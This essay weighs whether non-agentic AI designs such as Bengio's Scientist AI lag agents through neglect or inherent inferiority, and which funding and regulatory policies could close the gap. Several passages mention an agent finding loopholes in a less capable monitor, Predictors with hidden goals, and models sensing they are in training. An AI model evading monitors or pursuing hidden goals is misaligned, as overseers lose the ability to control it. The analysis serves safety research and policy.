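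Yoshua Bengio thinks the leading AI companies neglect other designs more for lack of attention than for lack of money. In an interview recorded in April 2026 for the 80,000 Hours podcast, he said that they concentrate on small changes to their current methods because they are afraid of falling behind. The host, Rob Wiblin, pointed out that a leading company would fall behind its main competitor if it moved 20% of its staff to an approach that failed, while a company that was already losing might find the gamble attractive. Wiblin also doubted Bengio's claim that Scientist AI could be more capable than today's models, because if it could, companies would already be investing in it. Bengio answered that they didn't really understand the idea and that he hadn't yet published the mathematics. He and his colleagues published it in July, so this explanation will become less convincing the longer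 companies go without investing.

Some of the money goes to agents for reasons other than an expectation that non-agentic designs will perform poorly. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, an online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book about the dangers of superintelligent AI, says that AI companies are making their systems agentic because users want it and it makes business sense. Research that improves a predictor can't make a customer who wants a job done prefer a forecast of how it would go. Only the money that investors withhold because they expect poor performance supports the neglect argument, since that expectation can be self-fulfilling.

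### How neglected are they?

LawZero, Bengio's organisation, has little money by industry standards. A Gates Foundation grant in August 2025 brought the total it had raised to more than $35 million, according to LawZero (2025). In the interview eight months later, Bengio gave about the same figure for philanthropic donations and said that talks with governments would probably bring in hundreds of millions soon. In July 2026 the chipmaker Nvidia donated computing resources, but LawZero (2026) did not say how much they were worth. Bengio thinks training a full-scale model from scratch would cost billions. The research team also seems to be small, since the main safety paper has 16 authors and only ten work at LawZero.

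Wiblin put AI companies' combined spending on data centres and training at hundreds of billions of dollars. It is fairer to compare the $35 million LawZero had raised from donors with only the spending on work specific to agents, such as building simulated workplaces where they practise by trial and error. The same data centres also run ordinary chatbots, and a non-agentic design would need similar ones. Companies don't publish how much they spend on agent-specific work, but 1% of $200 billion would be $2 billion, almost 60 times what LawZero had raised. Scientist AI has almost certainly been neglected by comparison.

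It is much harder to argue that non-agentic systems in general have been neglected. Shah and colleagues report that the computing power used to train leading AI systems has grown about fourfold a year for 14 years, a total increase of more than 200 million-fold. For most of that period, many of the best-funded systems recognised images, translated sentences or predicted the next word of a text. Wiblin recalled that models were already extremely knowledgeable when they still struggled to navigate a web page, and that it took a lot of additional training to make them useful agents. Predictors therefore led early, and agents later overtook them. This looks more like the cases Liebowitz and Margolis describe, in which a newcomer displaced the market leader because customers preferred it, than like lock-in.

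Bengio would reply that these were the wrong kind of predictor. A language model learns what a person would probably write, whether or not it is true, and companies then train it to give answers that people like. No large company has spent heavily on training one only to estimate what is true. The distinction is fair, but it means that quite a small part of the technology has been neglected. Bengio says that Scientist AI differs only in its training objective and data preparation, and can use the same raw text, chips and network designs as other models. If he is right, it will get most of the benefit of past spending on AI, so a lack of past spending can't explain a very large gap.

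Some non-agentic systems aren't behind. Shah and colleagues consider AlphaFold more accurate at predicting the shapes of proteins than the most capable scientists. Biologists want predictions from it, so they lose nothing from its inability to act. The non-agentic designs that have trouble competing are general-purpose systems.

### The case that agents are simply better

The best-known argument that the gap is inherent is *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, by the independent writer Gwern. Gwern compares "agent AIs", which act, with "tool AIs", which only give people information to act on, and concludes that agents will be more useful and more intelligent.

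Agents are more useful partly because people are slow. Suppose an AI system takes 60 minutes to plan a job and a person takes five minutes to check and approve the plan. Removing the person saves 8% of the time. If a better system plans the job in one minute, removing the person saves 83%. The incentive to remove people therefore grows as AI improves, even if their work stays just as valuable.

People can also make the result worse. In computer-assisted chess, strong players at first chose most of the moves themselves, but later they mostly picked among the computer's suggestions. By about 2007, according to Gwern, human mistakes increasingly decided games, some as trivial as clicking on the wrong square. Gwern expects customers to choose agents over tools unless the agents are considerably worse at the job.

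Gwern argues that a system that can act will also become better at prediction, because it can choose what to learn from. For example, suppose a learner has to locate a hidden boundary on a scale from 0 to 1, and can find out which side of the boundary a given point lies on. If the points are chosen at random, it needs on the order of 100 of them to locate the boundary to within 1%. A learner that picks its own points can test the middle of the remaining range each time, and needs only about seven. For a precision of 0.1%, the numbers are roughly 1,000 and ten.

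Gwern's main practical example is AlphaGo, which beat the world's best players at the board game Go. It first learned to predict the moves in records of human games, which brought it to about the level of a professional. It then became superhuman by playing against itself, because it could try positions that weren't in the records. Other skills may be impossible to learn from passively collected data. A robot arm that moves at random will almost never grip anything, so a record of its movements contains almost no information about how to grip.

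Gwern also offers a short proof. An agent can always choose not to act, in which case it is just a tool. The best agent therefore does at least as well as the best tool, and better wherever acting helps. The proof holds only if the agent has enough data to learn when it shouldn't act and enough time to benefit from its experiments.

The argument is valid for the best possible systems, but it doesn't show how large the gap is or what two teams could build for the same money. Gwern admits that systems which learn by acting are harder to build and can need much more computing power to train. He also calls reinforcement learning, the standard way to train them, a terrible way to learn anything complex from scratch. The proof also omits the cost of safety, which matters if an agent needs expensive safeguards and a predictor doesn't.

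Many of Gwern's examples are actions only in a very weak sense. A neural network can choose to focus on the most relevant part of a sentence or use more computation on a hard question, but these choices affect nothing outside the computer. Language models already focus on relevant text through a mechanism called attention, and Scientist AI could do the same. The real differences that remain are that agents can collect new data, run experiments and learn from the results of their own actions.

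Keeping a predictor non-agentic may be difficult too. *Aren't AIs just tools?* argues that AI systems tend to behave more like agents as training makes them more effective. Gwern was struck by how well GPT-3 could play an agent although it had only learned to predict text. Bengio shares this worry about models that imitate people, which is why he wants to separate claims from facts in the training data. Both sides see a danger in today's predictors, but they disagree about whether a different kind of training would remove it.

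### Bengio's answer

Wiblin asked Bengio about the objection that a system that only answers questions can't try things out, so it may end up less intelligent than one that can. Bengio replied that making the best prediction from the available information is a separate problem from working out which experiment would be most informative, and that a good predictor can help with the second problem too.

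The usual measure is *information gain*, the expected drop in uncertainty:

gain = H(before) − E[H(after)], where H = −Σ p · log₂ p.

H measures uncertainty in bits, p is the probability of each theory, and E is the average over the possible results. Suppose two theories are equally likely, so the uncertainty is one bit. If an experiment would succeed 90% of the time under one theory and 10% of the time under the other, either result leaves about 0.47 bits, so the gain is about 0.53 bits. An experiment with the same chance of success under both theories has a gain of zero. The Predictor could supply the probabilities. People could then run the most informative experiment, or an automated system could run it if a guardrail judged it safe.

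Bengio and colleagues allow the results to be added to the data for the next round of training, but they rule out rewarding the Predictor for the effects of its own answers. This delays learning, because somebody has to retrain or adjust the Predictor before it benefits from the results, whereas a system like AlphaGo can keep learning as it plays. The delay hardly matters for a drug trial that takes two years, but it matters much more in programming, where an agent can try thousands of changes a day and see at once which of them work.

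A predictor could also learn about actions from records of what others have done. Bengio says it could study how any agent used a web page and what happened next, without clicking on anything itself. In its first stage, AlphaGo learned from records of human games and became a strong player, but not a superhuman one. A predictor would do better with records of superhuman play, but someone would first have to build an agent that plays at that level, so a non-agentic design that relies on agents to explore for it would still need agents.

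Bengio's most ambitious answer is to turn the Predictor into an agent. A program can query it for the probability that each possible action would achieve the user's goal without causing harm, and then carry out the best one. Wiblin recalled that such systems used to be criticised for being easy to convert in this way, but LawZero now wants to do it on purpose. The conversion might close much of the gap in usefulness, since customers would get a system that can act. But the whole system would then be an agent, with a non-agentic part at its centre, so the best case for Scientist AI as a competitor to agents depends on giving up a fully non-agentic design.

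Bengio doesn't expect training a Scientist AI to cost much more than training an ordinary model of the same size. In the 80,000 Hours interview, Wiblin suggested that using one to monitor an existing agent would roughly double the computing bill, because a company would have to build two equally capable models. Bengio called this roughly right. He had said earlier in the interview that a guardrail needs less computing power because predicting harm is a specialised job. But he also warned that an agent could find loopholes in a monitor that wasn't as smart as itself. A guardrail that uses much less computing power than the agent therefore works only if recognising a dangerous plan takes much less intelligence than making one, and this may not be true of the plans that matter most.

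A similar training cost wouldn't guarantee a similar cost per use. The Predictor can answer immediately, or it can generate several possible explanations, evaluate each one and average the results. Ten explanations would take roughly ten times the computation. The guardrail then compares the risk of harm from releasing the answer with the risk from withholding it, so even an immediate answer takes at least three predictions. This doesn't have to be prohibitive, since ordinary reasoning models also use much more computation on hard questions.

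Bengio also thinks Scientist AI might be more capable than today's models. It would have to support its conclusions with separate statements that it can check against one another. It would also try to learn causal relationships, which often stay the same when circumstances change. Both are reasonable grounds for hope, but they come from the system's designer rather than from testing.

### What the safety proof covers

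The July 2026 paper is about safety, and people could easily mistake it for evidence that Scientist AI works well. Its central result is

P(dangerous) ≤ C · R.

R is the largest share of dangerous Predictors in any group when untrained, randomly initialised Predictors are grouped so that those in each group fit the training target about equally well. C is an upper limit on how many times larger training can make that share. If R were one in a billion and C were a thousand, the chance of ending up with a dangerous Predictor would be at most one in a million.

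Bengio and colleagues say that the theorem follows by simple algebra from the assumption that C is limited. Their main argument is about why both numbers should be small. To cause a disaster that needs many steps, a Predictor would have to underestimate the danger repeatedly and in a coordinated way. This is very unlikely to happen by accident, and training doesn't reward it. They support this argument with further mathematics, but they haven't measured either number on a real system.

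The published proof covers hidden goals in the Predictor itself, which is the hardest version to sell. It doesn't cover honest mistakes, deliberate misuse, or the safety of agents built on top of the Predictor. Those agents might compete with ordinary ones, but Bengio is still working on similar guarantees for them.

*An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026), LawZero's announcement of the paper, says that there is no trade-off between accuracy and safety. Here, an accurate Predictor is one that gives the probability an ideal reasoner would give with the same data and assumptions. If the data contain little evidence about a question, that probability may be close to 50%, which is honest but not much help. The guardrail may also withhold an answer when the harm is uncertain. Wiblin asked whether the Predictor might end up saying "I don't know" all the time outside mathematics and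 science. Bengio accepted that it could be very uncertain in some fields, and thought this better than false confidence. He is probably right about safety, but failing to give customers a useful answer is still a safety tax.

Even this kind of accuracy isn't guaranteed with a realistic amount of computation. The paper shows that the Predictor would approach the ideal with enough computation, but not how much is enough. It also assumes that a system which has seen established facts mainly in areas such as mathematics, programming and laboratory science will learn to judge what is true in politics or psychology, where it mostly sees what people have claimed. Bengio and colleagues say that experiments still have to confirm assumptions like this one.

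LawZero has proposed such experiments, and Bengio described two kinds in the interview. The first trains a small model from scratch, with fewer than about 10 billion parameters, and compares it with an ordinary model of the same size trained on the same data. The second continues training a large existing model with the new objective, which is much cheaper than starting over but gives up the mathematical guarantee. This second approach has already run into a practical problem, because most of the openly available models his team tried did worse on standard tests after a little extra training of any kind, probably because their developers had tuned them to those tests.

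LawZero's *Research* describes one experimental study, which tested whether existing models with 8 to 32 billion parameters can detect when researchers interfere with their internal calculations. They usually can. This result is relevant to whether a model might know that it is in training, but not to whether Scientist AI can compete.

A small comparison should be affordable. At $3 an hour for an advanced chip, each full training run in *Alignment Pretraining* would have cost about $60,000. Preparing the data and paying engineers would cost much more, but Bengio thinks LawZero has enough money for a proof of concept. Lack of money plausibly explains why there is no full-scale Scientist AI, but it doesn't explain well why there is no small one, except in the short term.

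### Neural networks and the hardware lottery

Neural networks are the most encouraging precedent for neglected designs. By the end of the 1980s researchers had many of the main ideas, including an efficient way to train a network with several layers and a type of network suited to images. But much of the field preferred other methods for the next two decades. Bengio was one of the relatively few researchers who kept working on neural networks. In 2012, three researchers at the University of Toronto won a major image recognition contest with a neural network that failed on about 15% of the images, compared with 26% for the runner-up. Within a few years neural networks dominated the field.

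Sara Hooker, a computer scientist then at Google, argued in her 2020 essay *The Hardware Lottery* that a research idea can win because it suits the available hardware and software, whether or not it is better than its rivals. Her examples include neural networks, which need huge numbers of simple calculations that can run at the same time. The ordinary processors of the 1980s and 1990s were bad at this, but graphics chips, which companies had developed for video games, were good at it.

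The neglect argument draws mainly on how long most experts were wrong about neural networks. They had tried them, found them disappointing and moved on, and for twenty years the poor results seemed to confirm their judgement. Someone who had measured the gap in 1995 and called it inherent would have made a serious mistake, and someone who dismisses Scientist AI now could be making the same one.

But more research money probably wouldn't have made neural networks competitive in 1995, because they also needed fast chips and large collections of labelled images. The chips came from another industry, as did the better batteries for California's electric cars. Ending the neglect didn't take a large investment either. The winning network of 2012 trained for less than a week on two graphics cards that anyone could buy. Once the chips and images were available, a small team could show that its approach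 was better, and this attracted funding.

Hardware also does little to explain why Scientist AI is behind, because it would run on the chips that companies already use for agents. Hooker's argument would apply better to a design that needed a different kind of chip. Scientist AI may have a milder disadvantage in software, since LawZero has to write its own tools for preparing data and training the Predictor, while agent developers can build on years of work.

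Neural networks are a famous case of a neglected idea because they succeeded. Researchers have neglected many other ideas with good reason, and nobody writes their history. The example of neural networks shows that a neglected design can turn out to be excellent, but it is almost no help in estimating the odds for the next one, which might be only one in fifty.

### How to tell neglect from inferiority

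Experiments could settle much of this disagreement. The most obvious is to train a non-agentic system and an agent on the same data with the same amount of computing power. Researchers would need to do this at several sizes, because the trend is more informative than any single gap. If the non-agentic system is 10 points behind with 1 billion parameters, 7 with 3 billion and 5 with 10 billion, scale may close the gap. If the gap grows with size, the money for a full-scale model would probably be wasted. The comparison should include the cost of each answer, and the agent should have whatever safeguards it needs to be about as safe as the non-agentic system.

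Equal computing power doesn't make the comparison completely fair, because developers have spent years improving their methods for building agents. A non-agentic system that performs worse could be an inferior design or just an unrefined one. A tie would be easier to interpret, because the non-agentic system would have matched the agent despite much less development work. When researchers retrain an existing model with a non-agentic objective, they should also give a copy of the original the same amount of ordinary training. Comparing the two would show how much of any drop in scores comes from the new objective and how much would have happened anyway.

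A second kind of evidence is how much each additional dollar of research achieves. Popp found that discoveries in energy technology became harder to make as a field matured, so a neglected design should improve quickly at first. But quick early progress doesn't show that more funding would close the gap. Suppose three grants of $10 million each reduce a gap from 40 points to 30, then 25, then 22.5. Each grant achieves half as much as the one before, and if that pattern continues, the gap will never fall below 20. If the grants instead reduce it to 30, 20 and 10, one more might close it. The gap is 30 points after the first grant in both cases, so only the results of later grants can distinguish them.

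Advances from the rest of the field that improve agents and predictors equally, such as new chips or better network designs, also shouldn't be credited to LawZero's research. Researchers could estimate LawZero's own contribution by retraining an early version of the Predictor with the newest general techniques and comparing it with the current version.

Comparing predictors and agents task by task would test Gwern's argument most directly. If agents are ahead because they can act, predictors should do worst where trial and error helps most, as in long programming jobs or controlling a robot. They should do about as well as agents at estimating a probability from a fixed set of documents. If a predictor was behind even there, its inability to act couldn't explain the gap. The design might be immature or bad, and further research would show which. But if several rounds of research brought the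 predictor level with agents at forecasting and left it far behind at programming, neglect would no longer be a good explanation for the programming gap.

Bengio expects the first customers to come from fields such as banking and the military, where a mistake can be disastrous and buyers might accept a less capable system if it was more reliable. Average performance across all tasks would be a misleading measure for these buyers. A bank that wants a second opinion on its AI agents' planned actions needs a system that is good at predicting harm, whether or not it can write software.

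## Whether investment or mandates could close the gap in time

A safe design has to match the AI agents that companies will be selling when it is ready, rather than today's, and agents keep getting better and cheaper. Solar power faced easier competition, since the costs of crude oil and nuclear power did not fall significantly over the long run.

### Chasing a moving rival

Let R(t) be the cost of the safe design after t years, divided by its rival's cost for the same work. Then

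R(t) = R₀ · [g^(1−s) / h]^t.

R₀ is the relative cost today, and the rival gets g times cheaper every year. Some of that progress, such as faster chips, also makes the safe design cheaper, and s is the share that does. The share is measured in logarithms, so if s is one half, the progress that makes the rival 36 times cheaper makes the safe design six times cheaper. The factor h is the further yearly improvement that has to come from work on the safe design itself.

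Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) estimate in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* that the computing power needed to train a model of a given capability has been falling about sixfold a year, which gives a g of about 6. Nobody has measured R₀ or s for a non-agentic design, so both must be assumed. Suppose the safe design costs ten times as much as its rival today and has two years to reach parity (R = 1). Then h must be about 3.2 if all of the rival's progress spills over, 7.7 if half does and 19 if none does.

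A safe design can get cheaper quickly and still become more expensive relative to its rival. If half the progress spills over and h is 2, the safe design becomes 24 times cheaper in two years, but the rival becomes 36 times cheaper, so the safe design's cost rises from 10 to 15 times the rival's. This ratio falls over time only if h is above g^(1−s), which is 2.4 in this case, and it rises every year if h is below that.

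The estimate of g is very uncertain. Ho and colleagues used three families of Meta's Llama models to work out how much capability extra computing power buys, then credited the rest of the progress to better methods. Two of the families imply that training gets four or five times cheaper a year, and the newest implies 20 times. The full range runs from no improvement to a 50-fold improvement. The estimate covers only training, and the cost of using a model may fall at a different rate.

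Progress may also have sped up since then. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, spent 11 weeks studying Anthropic in 2026 and estimated that the company was improving its models about twice as fast as before. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) notes that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on the analysis, and drops to 1.4 when it includes other companies' models. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) reports that one measure of the prediction error of OpenAI's models has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than from 2022 to 2025. Neither figure converts directly into g, but if the yearly improvement, measured in logarithms, had doubled, g would now be 36. The table shows the h this would require, and the h for a slower case in which efficiency doubles every eight months, the pace in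 Google DeepMind's safety plan.

| Rival's yearly improvement (g) | All progress spills over | Half spills over | None spills over |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.8 | 3.2 | 5.3 | 8.9 |
| 6 | 3.2 | 7.7 | 19 |
| 36 | 3.2 | 19 | 114 |

Solar panels have become about 12% cheaper a year, which corresponds to an h of 1.14, so no energy technology is a precedent for the numbers in this table. Anthropic's filters are a precedent, because the computation they require fell 29-fold in about a year. But a filter is a small component, and similar reductions are unlikely year after year for an entire AI system.

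The amount of money needed to catch up also depends on the spillover. Suppose that quadrupling total research spending on a design halves its cost, an invented but reasonable figure. If g is 6 and half the progress spills over, research has to cut the design's cost 60-fold in two years, which takes 3,600 times as much total spending. If spending starts at the $35 million that LawZero had raised, the total is $126 billion, which would strain even the largest companies. With full spillover, it is $3.5 billion, which a government or a single AI company could afford. With no spillover, it is about $4.5 trillion, which is out of the question.

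### What makes spillover high

Past progress should mostly carry over to any design that uses the same kind of network. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) trained small language models with and without the main recent inventions. Most of the improvements they tested reduced the computing power needed by less than a factor of two, and all of them together by less than a factor of ten. The exception was the switch from LSTMs, an older kind of network, to transformers, which today's language models use. This reduced it by a factor of 7.9 at one level of performance and 29 at a more demanding one. They estimate by extrapolation that this switch and a better balance between model size and training data account for 88% of the progress they could trace up to 2023, measured on a logarithmic scale.

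A safe design would inherit nearly all of this if it were built as a transformer, but perhaps very little if it needed a different kind of network. Yoshua Bengio says Scientist AI can use the same network designs as other models, which is a good reason to expect a high s for it.

More recent progress may carry over less well to LawZero's Predictor. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) reports that the OpenAI models GPT-4o and o3 predict text about equally well after their first stage of training, but have capability scores of 127 and 149. Much of the gain came from reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for doing tasks successfully. LawZero doesn't let training reward the Predictor for the effects of its answers, so it probably can't use some reinforcement learning methods.

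Spillover also depends on the safe design's computing budget. Gundlach and colleagues found that the savings from transformers grow with computing power, and other inventions may behave the same way. In *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, Davidson (2026) gives a made-up example of an invention that makes small training runs 1.1 times as efficient and very large ones four times as efficient. A team with only enough computing power for the small run would get about 7% of the benefit of the very large one, measured in logarithms. A grant of computing power can therefore raise s as well as h.

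Secrecy lowers spillover. When METR published its findings, Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the company said it wanted to withhold confidential information that could speed up other developers. An outside organisation such as LawZero has to work from what companies publish, while a team inside Anthropic or OpenAI could also use its colleagues' unpublished knowledge. The same design would therefore have a higher s if a leading company built it.

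AI itself may be the largest spillover. METR tentatively estimates that help from AI accounts for about 80% of Anthropic's current acceleration. Anyone can rent released models and use them to develop a safe design, though companies keep their best unreleased models in-house.

### What each policy would change

Different policies change different terms in the calculation. Research grants raise h, and subsidies make buyers willing to accept an R above 1. A requirement that makes agents more expensive lowers R₀, and a limit on how fast agents improve lowers g.

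Grants can pay for research that no company wants to do, so they are the natural way to fund a design without customers. Donors already fund LawZero this way, but such grants total far less than even the $3.5 billion in the full-spillover example.

A tax credit refunds only part of a company's spending, so it works best for research the company is already close to funding. In *Racing to Safety*, Eyal-Cohen and Arbel propose a credit for AI safety research because, they say, AI companies invest tens to hundreds of times more in making systems powerful than in making them safe. They would combine the credit with tax incentives for buyers, and would take back tax benefits from unsafe developers to fund public safety work. An earlier version, Eyal and Arbel's *Tax Levers for a Safer AI Future*, also included penalties that rise with continued non-compliance.

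The research credit is modeled on the US Orphan Drug Act of 1983, which gave drug companies a tax credit for work on rare diseases. Arbel (2026), in *Catalytic Regulation*, points out that these companies already had plenty of money, and that the credit changed where they spent it. AI companies have a similar problem. According to Arbel, OpenAI promised its safety team 20% of the computing power it had secured, but the team got only 1% to 2%.

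It is difficult to decide which research counts as safety research. Many safety benchmarks improve whenever a model becomes more capable, so a company could claim the credit for ordinary product development. Arbel replies that companies already have every reason to invest in capability, so it would be irrational to build elaborate schemes around a modest subsidy. This underestimates the problem, because a company can simply relabel work it was going to do anyway. The distinction is especially hard to draw for Scientist AI, since research on improving its predictions is also capability research.

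Arbel also suggests a credit for customers who buy AI services with a safety certificate, for example 10% of the price. A 10% credit offsets a safety tax of up to about 11%, which is more than enough for a filter that adds 1% to the cost. But a design that costs ten times as much as its rival would need a 90% credit. A credit at any politically realistic rate would therefore help add-on safeguards but not safe architectures.

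Public procurement avoids this problem, because a government can choose to pay far more than the market price for a small number of uses. Arbel's proposal would give companies with a good safety record priority for federal contracts, faster security clearances and access to government data. Companies could qualify whatever design they used, so Anthropic or OpenAI could do so with well-guarded agents. A contract that required a system without goals of its own, say to check the plans of military AI agents, would do more for a non-agentic design. It could provide an early market, as satellites did for solar panels.

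With an advance purchase commitment, a government promises to buy a product if someone develops it. Arbel cites Operation Warp Speed as a precedent, in which the US government used its purchasing power to speed up the development of COVID-19 vaccines. Such a commitment costs the government nothing if every developer fails, and it doesn't require officials to choose the winning design. But developers have to pay for the research themselves until they succeed, which large companies can do more easily than a non-profit organisation. The government also has to specify in advance what the product must do, which was much easier for a vaccine than it would be for a safe AI system.

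A performance standard lets developers choose how to meet it, so it helps a safe architecture only if agents can't meet it at low cost. If a filter that adds 1% to an agent's cost is enough to pass, the standard barely narrows the gap. It may still serve its purpose, which is safety rather than the success of a particular design, but it fails if it tests only for the dangers that filters can catch.

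A mandate for a particular design removes its rival from the market, so the design sells at any price. But if R were 10, customers would have to pay ten times as much for the same work or do without it, and the pressure to repeal the law would be intense. A smaller problem led California to give up most of its electric car mandate.

| Policy | What it changes | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Research grants | Raises h, and s if they pay for computing power | Donations to LawZero, already in place |
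| Tax credit for research | Raises h inside existing companies | Proposed by Eyal-Cohen and Arbel |
| Tax credit for buyers | Lets a certified system charge slightly more | Proposed by Arbel |
| Public procurement | Creates a few buyers who accept a high R | Proposed by Arbel |
| Advance purchase commitment | Rewards success after the fact | Vaccines, not yet AI in Arbel's examples |
| Performance standard | Lowers R₀ if agents find it expensive to meet | EU AI Act, adopted in 2024 |
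| Mandate for one design | Removes the rival | Electric cars in California |

Arbel's ideas were all still proposals when he published them in April 2026. He presents them partly as what can be done while the US government is hostile to stricter rules, and he hopes they will produce the knowledge that later laws would need.

### Slowing the rival down

Limits on the pace of AI development would lower g. They would also give a safe design more time, assuming the deadline arrives when agents reach a dangerous level of capability and not on a fixed date. If agents improved at half the current pace in logarithms, two years would become four. With R₀ still at 10, the required h falls sharply:

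| Share that spills over | Current pace, two years | Half the pace, four years |
|---|---|---|
| All | 3.2 | 1.8 |
| Half | 7.7 | 2.8 |
| None | 19 | 4.4 |

Any subsidy would make much less difference to a design with little spillover. In November 2026 Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed that AI companies adopt common limits on capability and commit not to pass each one until they are better able to understand and monitor their models. His main measure was *pretraining loss*, which measures how badly a model predicts text after the first stage of training. In December his counterpart at Anthropic welcomed the idea but described three drawbacks of the measure (Kaplan, 2026, *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*), so the companies hadn't yet agreed on what to limit.

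One drawback is that a limit on pretraining loss would not cover reinforcement learning. Companies under the limit would have a reason to get more out of that stage, as Lorica points out, even though it brings its own safety problems. They could also use the waiting time to find better training methods. A limit on loss alone might therefore slow g much less than assumed in the table, and it would push research towards the methods that a non-agentic design is least able to adopt.

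### When cheaper computing power makes AI less safe

A government could also try to help by making computing power cheaper. The model by Jensen and colleagues, in which developers divide their computing power between performance and safety, shows how this can backfire. Each developer's chance of winning the market equals its share of total performance, and a disaster hurts everyone. If the developers are identical, cheaper computing power makes a disaster more likely exactly when

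θ > α/β,

where θ is how much harder safety gets as performance improves, and α and β are how strongly safety and performance respond to computing power.

When computing power gets cheaper, developers buy more of it for both safety and performance. The extra safety work makes disaster less likely, but the extra performance makes safety harder to achieve, and the second effect is larger when θ is above the threshold. The threshold is 1 if safety and performance respond equally to computing power. Nobody knows the value of θ for AI, though the UK AI Security Institute's finding that newer models are harder to monitor suggests that θ isn't low.

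Subsidizing only one developer can work much better, but the subsidy must be very large. If one developer's computing power is cheap enough, its competitors can't keep up, and it can spend heavily on safety without losing its lead. In the model, this can bring the probability of disaster as close to zero as desired. This result assumes a fixed prize for winning. A company that earned more from every improvement in performance might spend the subsidy on performance instead.

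Moderate subsidies are less reliable. Jensen and colleagues find that subsidising a developer that is only somewhat more concerned about safety than its rivals often makes things worse, partly because the rivals cut corners to keep up. If safety gets considerably harder with performance, helping a weaker developer catch up is also a mistake, since a close race puts both developers under pressure. Subsidising the stronger one is better, but if safety gets harder still, the best policy is no subsidy. Jensen and colleagues tested these claims by solving the model for many combinations of values but didn't prove them in general.

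These results are evidence against a general subsidy for AI computing power. Such a subsidy also wouldn't help a safe design catch up, because its rival would get the same discount. The results apply less to a grant to LawZero, because the developers in the model all compete for one prize, whereas an organisation that isn't selling agents gives nobody a reason to cut corners. That could change once LawZero has a product that threatens other companies' sales. Jensen and colleagues suggest studying contracts that give a developer cheaper computing power in return for committing to a certain level of safety. Such contracts would deal with the problem more directly.

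### Should research money follow the leader?

*Regulating the Direction of Innovation* (Gans, 2024) shows that supporting a neglected technology in case the leading one turns out to be harmful isn't always the best use of research money, though economists often recommend it. In the paper's model, either of two technologies might be harmful, and people can find out only by using them. If a technology has a 30% chance of being harmful and half the economy uses it for a period without any sign of trouble, the chance drops to about 18%. If the whole economy uses it without trouble, the chance drops to zero.

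Each successful round of research adds a benefit Δ to a technology, and a harmful technology does damage δ, which lies between Δ and 2Δ. A harmful technology is therefore worth using after two successful rounds but not after one. Suppose Δ is 10 and δ is 12, A has had one successful round and proved harmful, and B is undeveloped and has a 30% chance of being harmful. If research improves only A, the net benefit is 20 − 12 = 8, and if it develops only B, the expected net benefit is 10 − 0.3 · 12 = 6.4. Most researchers should therefore work on A, even though everyone knows it is harmful.

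Gans calls this doubling down. With μ for the chance that B is harmful, A should get more than half of the researchers when

μ > 1 − Δ/δ.

If the damage is 16 instead of 12, A is worth 4 and B is worth 5.2, so B should get the larger share. B should also get the larger share if the damage is 12 but B has only a 10% chance of being harmful, because B is then worth 8.8. This last case is the closest to non-agentic AI, which its supporters favour because they think it is less likely to be dangerous. Gans's result is a serious objection to funding alternatives just for variety, but a much weaker objection to funding an alternative that people have good reason to think is safer.

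The market can also get the balance wrong. Researchers in the model choose projects by their average chance of success and ignore how little one more person adds to a crowded field. Too many therefore work on the leading technology, even when neither technology is harmful.

Gans also compares four policies for a technology that has proved harmful. A ban on research does worst, because people keep using the harmful version and nobody is allowed to improve it. A ban on use does better. A tax equal to the damage does at least as well as a ban on use, because it still allows use if the technology becomes good enough to justify its harm. Liability, which makes companies pay for damage after it happens, does at least as well as the tax. It also affects technologies not yet known to be harmful, because their users must consider the risk of being sued.

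### If the harm is irreversible

This ranking depends on assumptions that may fail for the most serious AI risks. In the model, people learn that a technology is harmful by suffering the harm, and they can then switch to the other technology at no cost. If the harm were a loss of control over AI systems, they might not be able to switch. Gans leaves irreversible decisions for later work, though he notes that they can change the value of learning.

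He does consider very large damage. If δ is more than 2Δ, a harmful technology is never worth using within the model's two periods, and the case for a ban becomes stronger. He also examines damage that grows in proportion to a technology's quality. Improving a harmful technology then doesn't reduce its harm relative to its quality, so the reason for doubling down disappears. This seems the more realistic assumption for an AI agent with dangerous goals, because greater ability would make it more dangerous as well as more useful.

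Another weakness of liability is that companies can't pay more than they own. Suppose an AI system has a one in a thousand chance of causing $10 trillion of damage, and its developer is worth $500 billion. The expected damage is $10 billion, but the developer can expect to pay only $500 million, or 5% of that, and would expect to pay nothing if the disaster also destroyed the courts. Gans includes a similar limit and finds that liability still does at least as well as the tax, but in his model the damage is never more than twice what one round of progress is worth.

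Gans says that when researchers can discover harm in the laboratory, there is a reason for caution before anyone uses the technology, and research that reveals harm becomes a priority. So the best policy probably differs from one risk to another. Liability is well suited to agents that delete files or give bad financial advice, because their mistakes are frequent, visible and small enough to recover from. For a danger that might appear only once, policy has to rely mainly on advance testing and restrictions, even though these will sometimes block a system that would have been harmless.

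### What a tailpipe has that AI lacks

Inspectors could measure a car's exhaust in grams per mile, but AI has no agreed unit of safety, or even of capability. Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, argues that no existing capability scale has units of constant size, as a thermometer does. Without such a scale, "the same work" in the definition of R is partly a matter of opinion. Even experts with inside access can struggle to say whether a model has crossed a threshold. In METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), the reviewers agree with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from its July models was low, but think it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

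An AI regulator could set limits on several narrow quantities instead of measuring safety as a whole. Grams of carbon monoxide per mile isn't a measure of public health, but it was close enough to be useful. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that the company report how much of its research AI performs, how well it oversees its AI agents' actions and how it divides its computing power, with outside evaluators checking the figures. These measures would make a law easier to enforce, but they wouldn't show whether a non-agentic design is safer than a guarded agent, which lawmakers would have to establish to justify favouring the non-agentic design.

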